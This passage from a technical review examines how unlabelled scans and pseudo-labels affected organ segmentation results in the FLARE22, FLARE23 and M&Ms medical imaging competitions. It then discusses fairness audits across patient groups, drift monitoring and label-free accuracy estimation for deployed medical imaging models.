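FLARE22 was a 2022 competition on outlining 13 abdominal organs in CT scans. *Unleashing the Strengths of Unlabeled Data in Pan-cancer Abdominal Organ Quantification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and results. Every team received 50 labeled scans from one medical center and 2,000 unlabeled scans from 21 others, and could not use other data or pretrained networks. Teams could get up to three scores a day on 50 tuning scans, but they could make only one successful submission to the test set, according to the rules on Grand Challenge's *Fast and Low-resource semi-supervised Abdominal oRgan sEgmentation in CT (FLARE 2022)* page.

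The organizers ran 48 programs on a hidden internal test set of 200 scans. Half of these patients had diseases that were absent from the training scans, such as stomach and ovarian cancer. After the competition, the organizers collected 200 more scans from each of three regions and ran 14 of the best programs on them. The source counts in the table, plus the 22 training sources, add up to the 53 medical groups in the whole dataset, so even the "internal" test hospitals seem to have supplied no training scans.

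The table gives the median Dice scores of the best programs in the 2023 preprint and in the journal version, *Unleashing the strengths of unlabelled data in deep learning-assisted pan-cancer abdominal organ* (2024). The last column gives the range of the middle half of the journal version's scores.

| Test set | Sources | Preprint | Journal | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 23 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 87.4–91.3% |
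| North American | 2 | 89.5% | 89.4% | 85.2–91.3% |
| European | 2 | 90.9% | 90.0% | 84.3–93.0% |
| Asian | 4 | 88.3% | 88.5% | 80.9–91.9% |

Median scores are barely lower at the outside hospitals, but scores there vary more. The lower quartile is 80.9% for the Asian set, compared with 87.4% for the internal set.

### Pseudo-labels in several rounds

The ranking combined accuracy, speed and use of computing resources. The most accurate program, from team aladdin5, finished 23rd because it ran nearly ten times slower than the top three. The winning team, blackbean, used large networks to make the pseudo-labels and a small one to outline the test scans.

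The large networks were versions of nnU-Net, a U-Net that configures itself for each dataset. Blackbean trained several of them on the 50 labeled scans, used them to outline the unlabeled scans, and retrained them on both sets. It repeated this for three rounds and dropped the outlines, or pseudo-labels, that changed a lot between rounds. It then trained the small network on the labeled scans and the remaining pseudo-labeled ones. On the tuning scans, the large networks averaged a Dice score of 0.906 and the small one 0.877. On the internal test set, the small network averaged 0.886 and took about 15 seconds per scan.

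A simple way to score the instability of an outline $\hat y$ between rounds $k$ and $k+1$ is

$$u=1-\text{Dice}\big(\hat y^{(k)},\hat y^{(k+1)}\big)$$

If a gallbladder covers 100 points of the scan in one round and 60 in the next, with 40 in common, $u$ is 0.5 and the filter would probably drop it. A liver that covers 10,000 points in both rounds, with 9,800 in common, has a $u$ of 0.02 and stays.

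The filter detects doubtful outlines, but it can't detect an error that every round repeats. In the worked example with 10% of hospital B's patients diseased, retraining moved the cut-off from 1.56 to 1.61 between the first and second rounds. Only 1.5% of patients changed label, so a stability filter would have kept nearly all of the wrong labels, which made up about a quarter of the total.

### How much the unlabeled scans added

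The organizers compared the top programs with versions that did not use the unlabeled scans. On the internal test set, the unlabeled scans significantly improved every program, raising the Dice score by 9.8% on average and by as much as 26.8% for a team called hmi306. A chart shows that the gains were also consistent on the three outside cohorts.

FLARE22's result at outside hospitals is still the more valuable one because it includes a labeled-only baseline, which the mixed-domain work's experiments with a held-out hospital lacked. Pooled unlabeled images improved the models at hospitals that had contributed no images.

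The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. *Combining Self-Training and Hybrid Architecture for Semi-supervised Abdominal Organ Segmentation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes hmi306's entry, which also used a large teacher and a small student. The next table compares its scores on the tuning scans with those of another entry, described in *3D Cross-Pseudo Supervision (3D-CPS)* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

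| Network | Labeled scans only | With unlabeled scans |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, small | 0.689 | 0.896 |
| Liu and colleagues, large (the teacher) | 0.876 | |
| Huang and colleagues, 3D | 0.863 | 0.879 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2D | 0.785 | 0.807 |

The small network gained 21 points, but 19 of those only brought it level with its teacher, which had never trained on an unlabeled scan. The other 2 points are close to what Huang and colleagues gained with cross pseudo supervision. The small network was weak by itself because it processes the whole scan at low resolution. Its teacher had already learned the task from 50 labeled scans, and the unlabeled scans mainly served to transfer that knowledge to the small network.

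This is still useful to a hospital that needs a fast program, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from unlabeled scans. Some of the 9.8% average probably comes from the same source, because the ranking rewarded small networks. Comparing each student with its own teacher on the outside cohorts would separate the two effects.

The choice of programs also favors a positive result, since the organizers picked the 14 programs because they had done well. They say the best teams differed from the rest mainly in using the unlabeled scans successfully. Teams whose pseudo-labels did harm would mostly have ended up among the other 34. FLARE22 is therefore good evidence that pooled scans can help, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

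### Why pooling worked here

The teacher models were already accurate before they labeled any scans. In these two entries, an nnU-Net trained only on the 50 labeled scans scored about 0.85 to 0.86 on the tuning scans. *Med-Query* (2022), which describes a third entry, also reports very good results from the labeled scans alone. By contrast, the U-Net trained only on labeled data in the mixed-domain benchmark scored 29.6% on the prostate.

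Liu and colleagues' teacher scored 0.876 on average and 0.731 on the gallbladder, its worst organ. If the predicted and true outlines are the same size, the teacher missed 12% of an organ on average and 27% of the gallbladder. Both are below the one-third limit in Wei and colleagues' theorem, so a student could in principle correct the mistakes. The student scored higher than the teacher on most organs and reached 0.835 on the gallbladder.

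CT scans of organs also avoid several of the shifts that cause problems in other imaging tasks. Nearly every patient has a liver and two kidneys, so the classes occur in similar proportions at every hospital. CT brightness is standardized, and the organizers had all the test outlines drawn or corrected under one written protocol. Ultrasound images depend far more on the operator, so success on CT is a poor predictor of results in competitions such as FUGC, where the task is to outline the cervix in ultrasound images.

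Large organs made the pseudo-labels safer but accounted for little of the improvement. In Huang and colleagues' 3D network, the liver score rose by only 0.3 points, because the model trained only on labeled images already scored 97.2% and had little room to improve. The scores for both kidneys fell slightly, while the gallbladder score rose by 8.4 points.

The timing of the pseudo-labels may also have helped. The best teams trained their teacher models before labeling began, as Noisy Student did on Camelyon17. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a mean teacher instead in *Uncertainty-aware Mean Teacher Framework* and reported an average Dice score of 0.747, well below nnU-Net's score with labels alone, but their network was also different. Huang and colleagues made new pseudo-labels throughout training and still gained about 2 points. They gradually raised the weight on the unlabeled loss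 from 0 to 0.5 to limit the effect of poor early labels.

The variety of the unlabeled scans is the explanation that matters most for pooling, but the competition did not test it. In the organizers' examples, programs trained without unlabeled scans made errors when the image contrast changed, and adding unlabeled scans reduced those errors. This suggests variety helped. However, every team received the same 2,000 scans from 21 centers, and the organizers did not compare them with 2,000 scans from a single center.

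Pseudo-labels from a good teacher can still make a network worse on some scans. All 50 labeled scans came from patients with pancreas disease, while the unlabeled scans included patients with liver disease. Liu and colleagues show a scan with a large liver tumor on which their small network outlined a fairly complete liver after training on the labeled scans alone, but a worse one after training on pseudo-labels. They suspect that the teacher, which had learned from livers without disease, produced many wrong labels for diseased ones. The average score rose by 21 points in the same experiment, so a team that looked only at the average would have missed this problem.

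The scores may be slightly too high. The organizers used U-Nets to draft the reference outlines, which radiologists then corrected, and 80% of the teams also used U-Nets. Any small errors the radiologists left in place would raise the scores of programs that make similar errors.

### M&Ms: 25 unlabeled scans from a third manufacturer

The M&Ms competition of 2020, whose heart MRI scans later became part of the mixed-domain benchmark, had a much smaller unlabeled set. Campello, Gkontra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation*, gave the teams labeled scans of 75 patients from Siemens machines and 75 from Philips, plus unlabeled scans of 25 patients from General Electric (GE) machines. The hidden test set had scans of 40 patients for each of these manufacturers and 40 for Canon, which was absent from training. The ranking gave GE and Canon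 twice the weight of Siemens and Philips, so a team that adapted well to GE would have had an advantage.

Few teams seem to have trained on the GE scans, though Campello and colleagues do not report how many did. Ten of the 14 teams used only data augmentation to handle the differences between manufacturers. Three used domain adaptation, which is meant to remove those differences from the images or from the network's features. Those three teams and the four that generated synthetic images are the most likely to have used the GE scans.

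The table shows Dice scores averaged over the three heart structures. The second-place entry, described in *Semi-supervised Cardiac Image Segmentation via Label Propagation and Style Transfer* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), was semi-supervised, but its unlabeled images came from the same patients as its labeled images.

| Entry | Siemens and Philips (labeled) | GE (unlabeled) | Canon (absent) |
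|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place, augmentation | 89.1 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| 2nd place, Zhang and colleagues | 88.8 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| 4th place, domain adaptation | 87.7 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| 6th place, domain adaptation | 87.9 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| 10th place, domain adaptation | 85.3 | 80.2 | 84.6 |
| Organizers' nnU-Net baseline | 86.7 | 84.4 | 85.6 |

If the GE scans had helped, the teams that used domain adaptation should have done better on GE than on Canon, relative to the other entries. The 4th-place team did, by 1.4 points, and so did the 6th-place team, by 0.7, but the 10th-place team did 4.4 points worse on GE. The winner used no domain adaptation, and none of the three teams beat it on GE. Campello and colleagues conclude that adaptation worked no better than thorough augmentation.

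They also report that, across all the teams, accuracy was highest at hospitals with labeled training scans, lower at the hospital with only unlabeled ones, and lowest at hospitals with none. This ordering is not evidence that the unlabeled scans helped, because the results include teams that did not use them. The hospitals also differ in difficulty. One of the two that supplied no training images used a 3-tesla Siemens machine, while every training scan came from 1.5-tesla machines.

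Zhang and colleagues used a different source of unlabeled images, the heart MRI frames that experts had not outlined. Each scan is a short film of 25 to 30 frames, and the experts had outlined only two, at the fullest and most contracted points of the heartbeat. For each frame in between, the team computed how each of the two outlined frames would have to deform to match it. They then applied the smaller deformation to the corresponding expert outline and used the result as a pseudo-label. No network makes these labels, so a network's errors can't feed back into them. The team trained the network on both kinds of label, then trained it further on the expert outlines alone.

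On 40 tuning patients, combining this method with matching image brightness across manufacturers beat the team's baseline by 0.3 points on Siemens, 0.5 on Philips, 1.5 on GE and 0.8 on Canon. As with brain metastases and colorectal cancer, the gains were larger at hospitals other than those that supplied the images. But each figure comes from ten patients, and brightness matching alone could explain much of the pattern. In a separate test on 30 training patients, the pseudo-labels added 0.5 points and the brightness matching another 0.6.

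The results of the two competitions are compatible. FLARE22 supplied 40 unlabeled scans for every labeled one, while M&Ms supplied one unlabeled patient for every six labeled ones. The M&Ms teams could also train a strong model on labeled data alone, because they had 150 labeled patients imaged on scanners from two manufacturers. Unlabeled scans usually help less as the amount of labeled data grows.

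### FLARE23: adding tumors

The next edition of FLARE added tumors to the task. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Organ and Pan-cancer Segmentation in Abdomen CT*, supplied 2,200 scans with some organs or tumors labeled and 1,800 unlabeled scans. The hidden test set of 400 scans included some from Asian centers that had contributed no training images. The top five teams all used pseudo-labels.

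Partial labels can also train a model on errors. If experts outlined only the kidneys in a scan, ordinary training treats the unmarked liver as background and penalizes the network for finding it. The second-place team, citi, avoided this by merging the network's outputs for the unlabeled organs with its output for background, so that either answer counted as correct. It also pasted labeled tumors, with some surrounding tissue, into scans without tumor labels.

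Two of the top teams made their first organ labels with programs from FLARE22. The winner, aladdin5, used the most accurate FLARE22 program, and the fifth-place team used the program that won FLARE22. Each new edition therefore has better labeling programs to start from, but errors such as incomplete outlines of diseased livers can also pass from one competition to the next.

The winning program averaged a Dice score of 92.3% for organs and only 64.9% for tumors, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points across patients. The areas that the top teams marked as tumor were usually correct, but the teams missed many tumors. In pseudo-labeling, a teacher model that misses a tumor labels it as normal tissue, and a student model trained on that label learns to miss similar ones. This may have contributed to the missed tumors, but small size and faint edges also make tumors hard to find, and the ranking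 can't separate these causes. Retraining the winning program without the 1,800 unlabeled scans and comparing how many tumors each version finds at the Asian centers would show whether those scans helped or hurt.

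## Audits: unequal results across patient groups and failures that go unnoticed

In FLARE22, training on pseudo-labels raised one small network's average Dice score by 21 points but worsened its outline of a diseased liver. An average can hide similar losses across a whole group of patients. A hospital with no fresh labels can't find these losses by measuring accuracy, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

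### Who gains most from unlabeled data

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured how evenly the gains from semi-supervised learning are spread. For a group of examples $\mathcal P$, their benefit ratio is

$$\text{BR}(\mathcal P)=\frac{a_{\text{semi}}(\mathcal P)-a_{\text{baseline}}(\mathcal P)}{a_{\text{ideal}}(\mathcal P)-a_{\text{baseline}}(\mathcal P)}$$

Here $a_{\text{baseline}}$ is the accuracy on that group after training on the labeled data alone, $a_{\text{semi}}$ is the accuracy after adding unlabeled data, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy if all the data had labels. Suppose these are 70%, 78% and 90% for older patients. The ratio is 0.4, so adding the unlabeled data produced 40% of the accuracy gain that labeling it would have produced. A negative ratio means the group lost accuracy.

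Researchers trained MixMatch and two other semi-supervised methods on everyday photographs and on text. Classes with higher baseline accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios, even when every class had the same number of examples. In one run on CIFAR-10, with 25 labels for some classes and 12 for others, accuracy on cars kept rising while accuracy on dogs fell.

The cause is the quality of the pseudo-labels. If every image has one clearly correct label and the pseudo-labels are sharp, their bound on the error simplifies to

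$$R_{\text{semi}}\ \le\ \frac{N_U}{N}\,\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $\eta$ is the baseline's error, $N_U$ the number of unlabeled examples and $N$ the total. With labels alone, the first term disappears and $N$ becomes the number of labeled examples. Take a group with 200 labeled and 9,800 unlabeled patients, and $\delta=0.05$. The bound from labels alone is 20.9%. With the unlabeled patients it is 12.8% if the baseline's error is 10%, and 27.5% if it is 25%. These are upper limits, so the point where gain turns into loss (a baseline error of about 18% here) is only a rough guide. The bound also assumes a single round of pseudo-labeling, and it gives the student no credit for correcting its teacher, which Wei and colleagues proved is possible when each class is well connected.

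The only test by ethnicity used online comments, which a model had to classify as toxic or harmless. The test grouped the comments by whether they mentioned Asian, Black, Latino or white people, and by whether they were toxic.

| Training data | Lowest benefit ratio | Highest | Groups that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | −13.8% | 29.5% | 3 of 8 |
| 400 labels, balanced across groups | −11.3% | 33.9% | 2 of 8 |
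| The same, unlabeled comments also balanced | −7.4% | 40.6% | 1 of 8 |
| 800 labels, everything balanced | 3.9% | 25.0% | 0 of 8 |

Balancing and extra labels seem to help, but the groups that lost accuracy changed from row to row, so part of the pattern may be chance.

Zhu and colleagues used no medical images, but the colorectal cancer study by Yu and colleagues allows a rough check, with hospitals as the groups and AUC instead of accuracy. The benefit ratio was 0.71 at Xiangya Hospital and 0.96 for the average of the 12 test sets, where the baseline was much weaker. The patients with the worse baseline gained more, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found with photographs.

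A likely reason is that all the unlabeled patches came from Xiangya. The baseline made many mistakes on slides from other hospitals, but those slides were not in the training pool, so the mistakes never became pseudo-labels. A group is most at risk when the baseline handles it badly and it also supplies unlabeled images.

### Age, sex and ethnicity in medical images

Very few audits compare a semi-supervised medical imaging model with a baseline trained only on the labeled data by age, sex or ethnicity. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related training methods.

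The closest experiment is in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), which used breast MRI scans with two outlines of each tumor, one from expert radiologists and one from an nnU-Net trained on other data. The nnU-Net's outlines were worse for younger women, who got a high-quality outline about 70% as often as older women. The team trained one network on each kind of outline, with 349 patients per age group, and scored both against the experts' outlines.

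| Outlines used in training | Age 40 or under | 40 to 55 | 55 or over | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Machine's | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Training on the machine's outlines lowered the Dice score in every group, by 0.051 for the youngest patients and 0.025 for the oldest. This setup reasonably approximates a teacher model from one source labeling scans from another. Full semi-supervised learning would also use expert outlines, which this network never saw, so the result shows unequal harm rather than unequal benefit.

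Much of the 66% widening of the gap, to 0.066, could also be noise, because a change that should have had little effect widened it too. In another run, Parikh and colleagues replaced expert outlines with the machine's only for the oldest group, and only where the machine had done well. They describe the gap as stable, but it rose from 0.040 to 0.057.

The network trained on expert outlines had an age gap of 0.040, but the gap came out at 0.056 when the same network was scored against the machine's outlines. A team that checks its model against pseudo-labels can therefore get the size of a gap wrong.

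A gap between patient groups that a team has closed at one hospital may reopen at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 ordinary supervised networks on chest X-rays from Boston and compared how often they missed disease in different patient groups. The difference reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several training methods nearly closed such gaps in Boston without a notable loss of accuracy.

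The team then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate at the other hospitals, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more the link was positive but weak. The fairest model at one hospital could therefore be unfair at another. Models whose internal features contained less information about a patient's age, sex or race often stayed fairer at other hospitals.

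Very large models also give unequal results across patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a chest X-ray model on 48 findings in a Spanish dataset. For 31 findings, the model's miss rate differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points. For 45, it differed between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 by more than 20 points. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* found that models pre-trained without labels still represented eyes of different ages differently, which probably contributed to their unequal results.

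Some results are more favorable. In *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined several labeled collections of skin photographs with images from the target collection. They report less bias against minority groups, although they used no technique aimed at fairness. Their study is the nearest thing to an audit of semi-supervised learning on medical images.

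Work on health records shows that pseudo-labels can improve the training labels for each group even when they catch more cases in one group than in another. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, pseudo-labels caught 92.3% of cases among African American patients and 67.4% among East Asian patients. Fewer East Asian patients had the disease, so the method added fewer positive labels for them. But the share of "healthy" training labels that were wrong fell in both groups, from 16.7% to 1.4% among African American patients and from 16.1% to 3.6% among East Asian patients. *Clinically Informed Semi-Supervised Learning Improves Disease Annotation and Equity* reports fairer results by race for a glaucoma model that uses clinical notes. Its test set had only 105 patients across three racial groups, so the estimate for each group is imprecise.

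### What drift monitors catch and miss

A drift monitor compares recent images with a reference set from the period when the model worked well, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Drift monitors don't need labels. Some compare the images, usually using a neural network's internal features, and others compare the model's output probabilities.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested performance tracking and data drift monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system near Toronto took from 2016 to 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, the AUC of the 14-disease classifier barely moved, although radiologists could see that the images had changed. A monitor that combined image features and classifier outputs detected the change, with some delay.

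They also created shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with images of patients from one group. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. This is partly because the younger group was rarer, so its share nearly doubled, from 6% to 11%, while the older group's rose from 62% to 73%. Rarity can't explain all of the difference, though, because the monitor detected an increase in inpatients, the most common type of patient, more easily than an increase in outpatients. With samples of 500 images, it never detected an increase in men. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

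Image monitors and output monitors miss nearly opposite kinds of shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested both on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The output monitor was best at detecting prevalence shifts, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the sex mix of chest X-ray patients and 25% of changes in the mix of mammography scanners. Most image monitors detected at least 80% of those scanner changes, but on average they missed more than half of the prevalence shifts, even with 1,000 images. Using both types together detected over 80% of nearly every kind of shift with 1,000 images.

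A monitor that tracks images or model outputs can miss a change in labeling practice. If radiologists at a new hospital call the same image "suspicious" more often, neither the images nor the model's outputs change.

The kind of shift matters because the remedies differ. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) estimates prevalence from a model's outputs, on the assumption that a given disease looks the same everywhere. With two classes, the estimate is

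$$\hat\pi=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

where $r$ is the share of patients the model now calls diseased, and TPR and FPR are the shares of diseased and healthy patients it called diseased at the original hospital. In the worked example, these were 93.3% and 6.7%. At hospital B, where the scanner adds 1 to every score and half the patients are ill, the model calls 65.1% of them diseased. The formula returns a prevalence of 67%, and moving the cut-off to suit that estimate raises the error from 15.7% to 20.1%.

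Two shifts can also cancel out in the model's rate of positive results. If another hospital's scanner subtracts 1 from every score and 72% of its patients have the disease, the model calls 50% of all patients diseased, the same as at hospital A, but misses 31% of those who have the disease. A monitor that counted only positive results would not raise an alarm, though one that compared the whole distribution of scores could.

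Roschewitz and colleagues built a program to tell the shifts apart. It estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference images to match it and compares them with the new images again. If the difference in image features disappears, prevalence was the cause. Otherwise, the images themselves have changed, and a further test on the outputs shows whether prevalence changed as well. With 1,000 images, the program identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. The researchers built these test sets by resampling public data, so a real hospital's mix of changes could be harder to identify.

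### An alarm does not mean the model is worse

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changed contrast. An image monitor flagged 97% of the altered sets, and an output monitor flagged 52%. They then changed the network's internal features only in directions that its final layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places, so no diagnosis could change, but the image monitor raised an alarm every time.

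Output monitors predicted increases in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and truth, better than losses of AUC. The average change in the model's probabilities predicted the Brier score increase with less than half the error of a simple guess, but did 63% worse than guessing for the AUC loss. All the alterations used the same patients, so the study did not test prevalence shift, and both of its main classifiers were weak, with AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714.

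Monitoring alarms have coincided with drops in model performance when the change in the data was large. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. Its monitor reacted to sudden changes in the make of the X-ray machine, in patients' ages and, more weakly, in hospital department, and AUC fell in every case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* reports that monitoring detected a switch from adult to child X-rays and from one public dataset to another. Monitors are least reliable for small changes, which hospitals are also least likely to notice in other ways.

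### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital would rather have an estimate of accuracy than an alarm. Regulators could also use the estimate, since unusually low accuracy at a new site could reveal an unidentified risk, as *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) points out.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. At hospital A in the worked example, average confidence is 93.3%, which equals the true accuracy. At hospital B, with the scanner difference and 10% of patients diseased, average confidence is 86.5% but accuracy is 72.2%. Confidence drops only about a third as much as accuracy does.

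Semi-supervised learning probably makes this estimate worse, because it inflates the model's confidence on the same images the hospital would use to estimate accuracy. The studies by Kore and colleagues, Roschewitz and colleagues, and Badea and colleagues did not test this, because they all monitored classifiers trained on labels.

Ranking models is easier than estimating how accurate each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals by training extra classifiers on opposing pseudo-labels and measuring how far they disagreed. The best rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which for six models means that one adjacent pair was swapped. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the top model is good enough to use.

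Simulating a shift before deployment has also predicted its effects fairly well. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) altered chest X-rays to imitate another scanner or patient group and measured how the model's performance changed. The simulated changes in performance correlated with the real changes at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. Agreement in rank order was weaker, at 0.49. Shifts in patient mix had smaller and more variable effects than scanner shifts and were harder to predict.

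### Tuning without the target's labels

Every method here has settings that must be chosen using labels, such as the confidence threshold and the weight on the unlabeled loss. On Camelyon17, Sagawa and colleagues could tune on labels from a separate hospital, which favors settings that work well when the hospital changes. A team with labels from only one hospital can't do this, so it can expect worse results than the published ones.

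Tuning on the test hospital's labels inflates measured accuracy more. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and a team scores each on 62 images, the size of the COVID-19 test set used by Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues. If the scores varied independently, the best score would average 89.5%. Scores on the same images are correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller, but none of it would carry over to new patients.

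Ottesen and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing each model with Stanford's labels alone. Their gains at Yale therefore don't depend on labels from Yale, although the smaller of their two tuning sets has only 11 scans, which makes the choice of the best model less reliable.

Weill and Wang, who used pseudo-labels to choose between models, give two rules. The first is to use probabilities instead of hard labels. If a patch has a 70% chance of showing tumor but gets the hard label "tumor", a model that predicts 99% has a loss of 0.01, while a model that predicts 70% has a loss of 0.36. With a soft label of 0.7, the losses are 1.39 and 0.61, so the better-calibrated model is chosen. The second rule is to apply less smoothing to the model that makes the pseudo-labels than would be best for predicting at the original hospital. Its labels are then noisier but less biased, and bias does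 more damage to the ranking of the candidate models.

### Retraining on local images

After a hospital retrains a model on its own unlabeled images, the old test results no longer describe the model's performance. Kore and colleagues note that regulatory best-practice guidelines call for a thorough evaluation on the population where the model will be used, followed by monitoring. Evaluating the retrained model this way requires local labels, even though the retraining did not.

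Checking a model's performance on each patient group takes far more labels than checking its average performance across all patients. Suppose a hospital labels 200 images from each of four groups, and 10% of patients are ill. Each group then has about 20 ill patients, and if the model finds 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points. Narrowing that to 5 points for every group would take nearly 10,000 labeled images in total. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) puts the time to label a medical image at 2 to 15 minutes, so labeling them all would take one person 8 to 62 forty-hour weeks.

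That paper proposes adding unlabeled cases to the audit, because estimates from labeled cases alone are imprecise and can miss a gap between groups. Using unlabeled images this way is safer than retraining the model on them, since a wrong guess about an unlabeled case can distort the audit but can't change the model's predictions.
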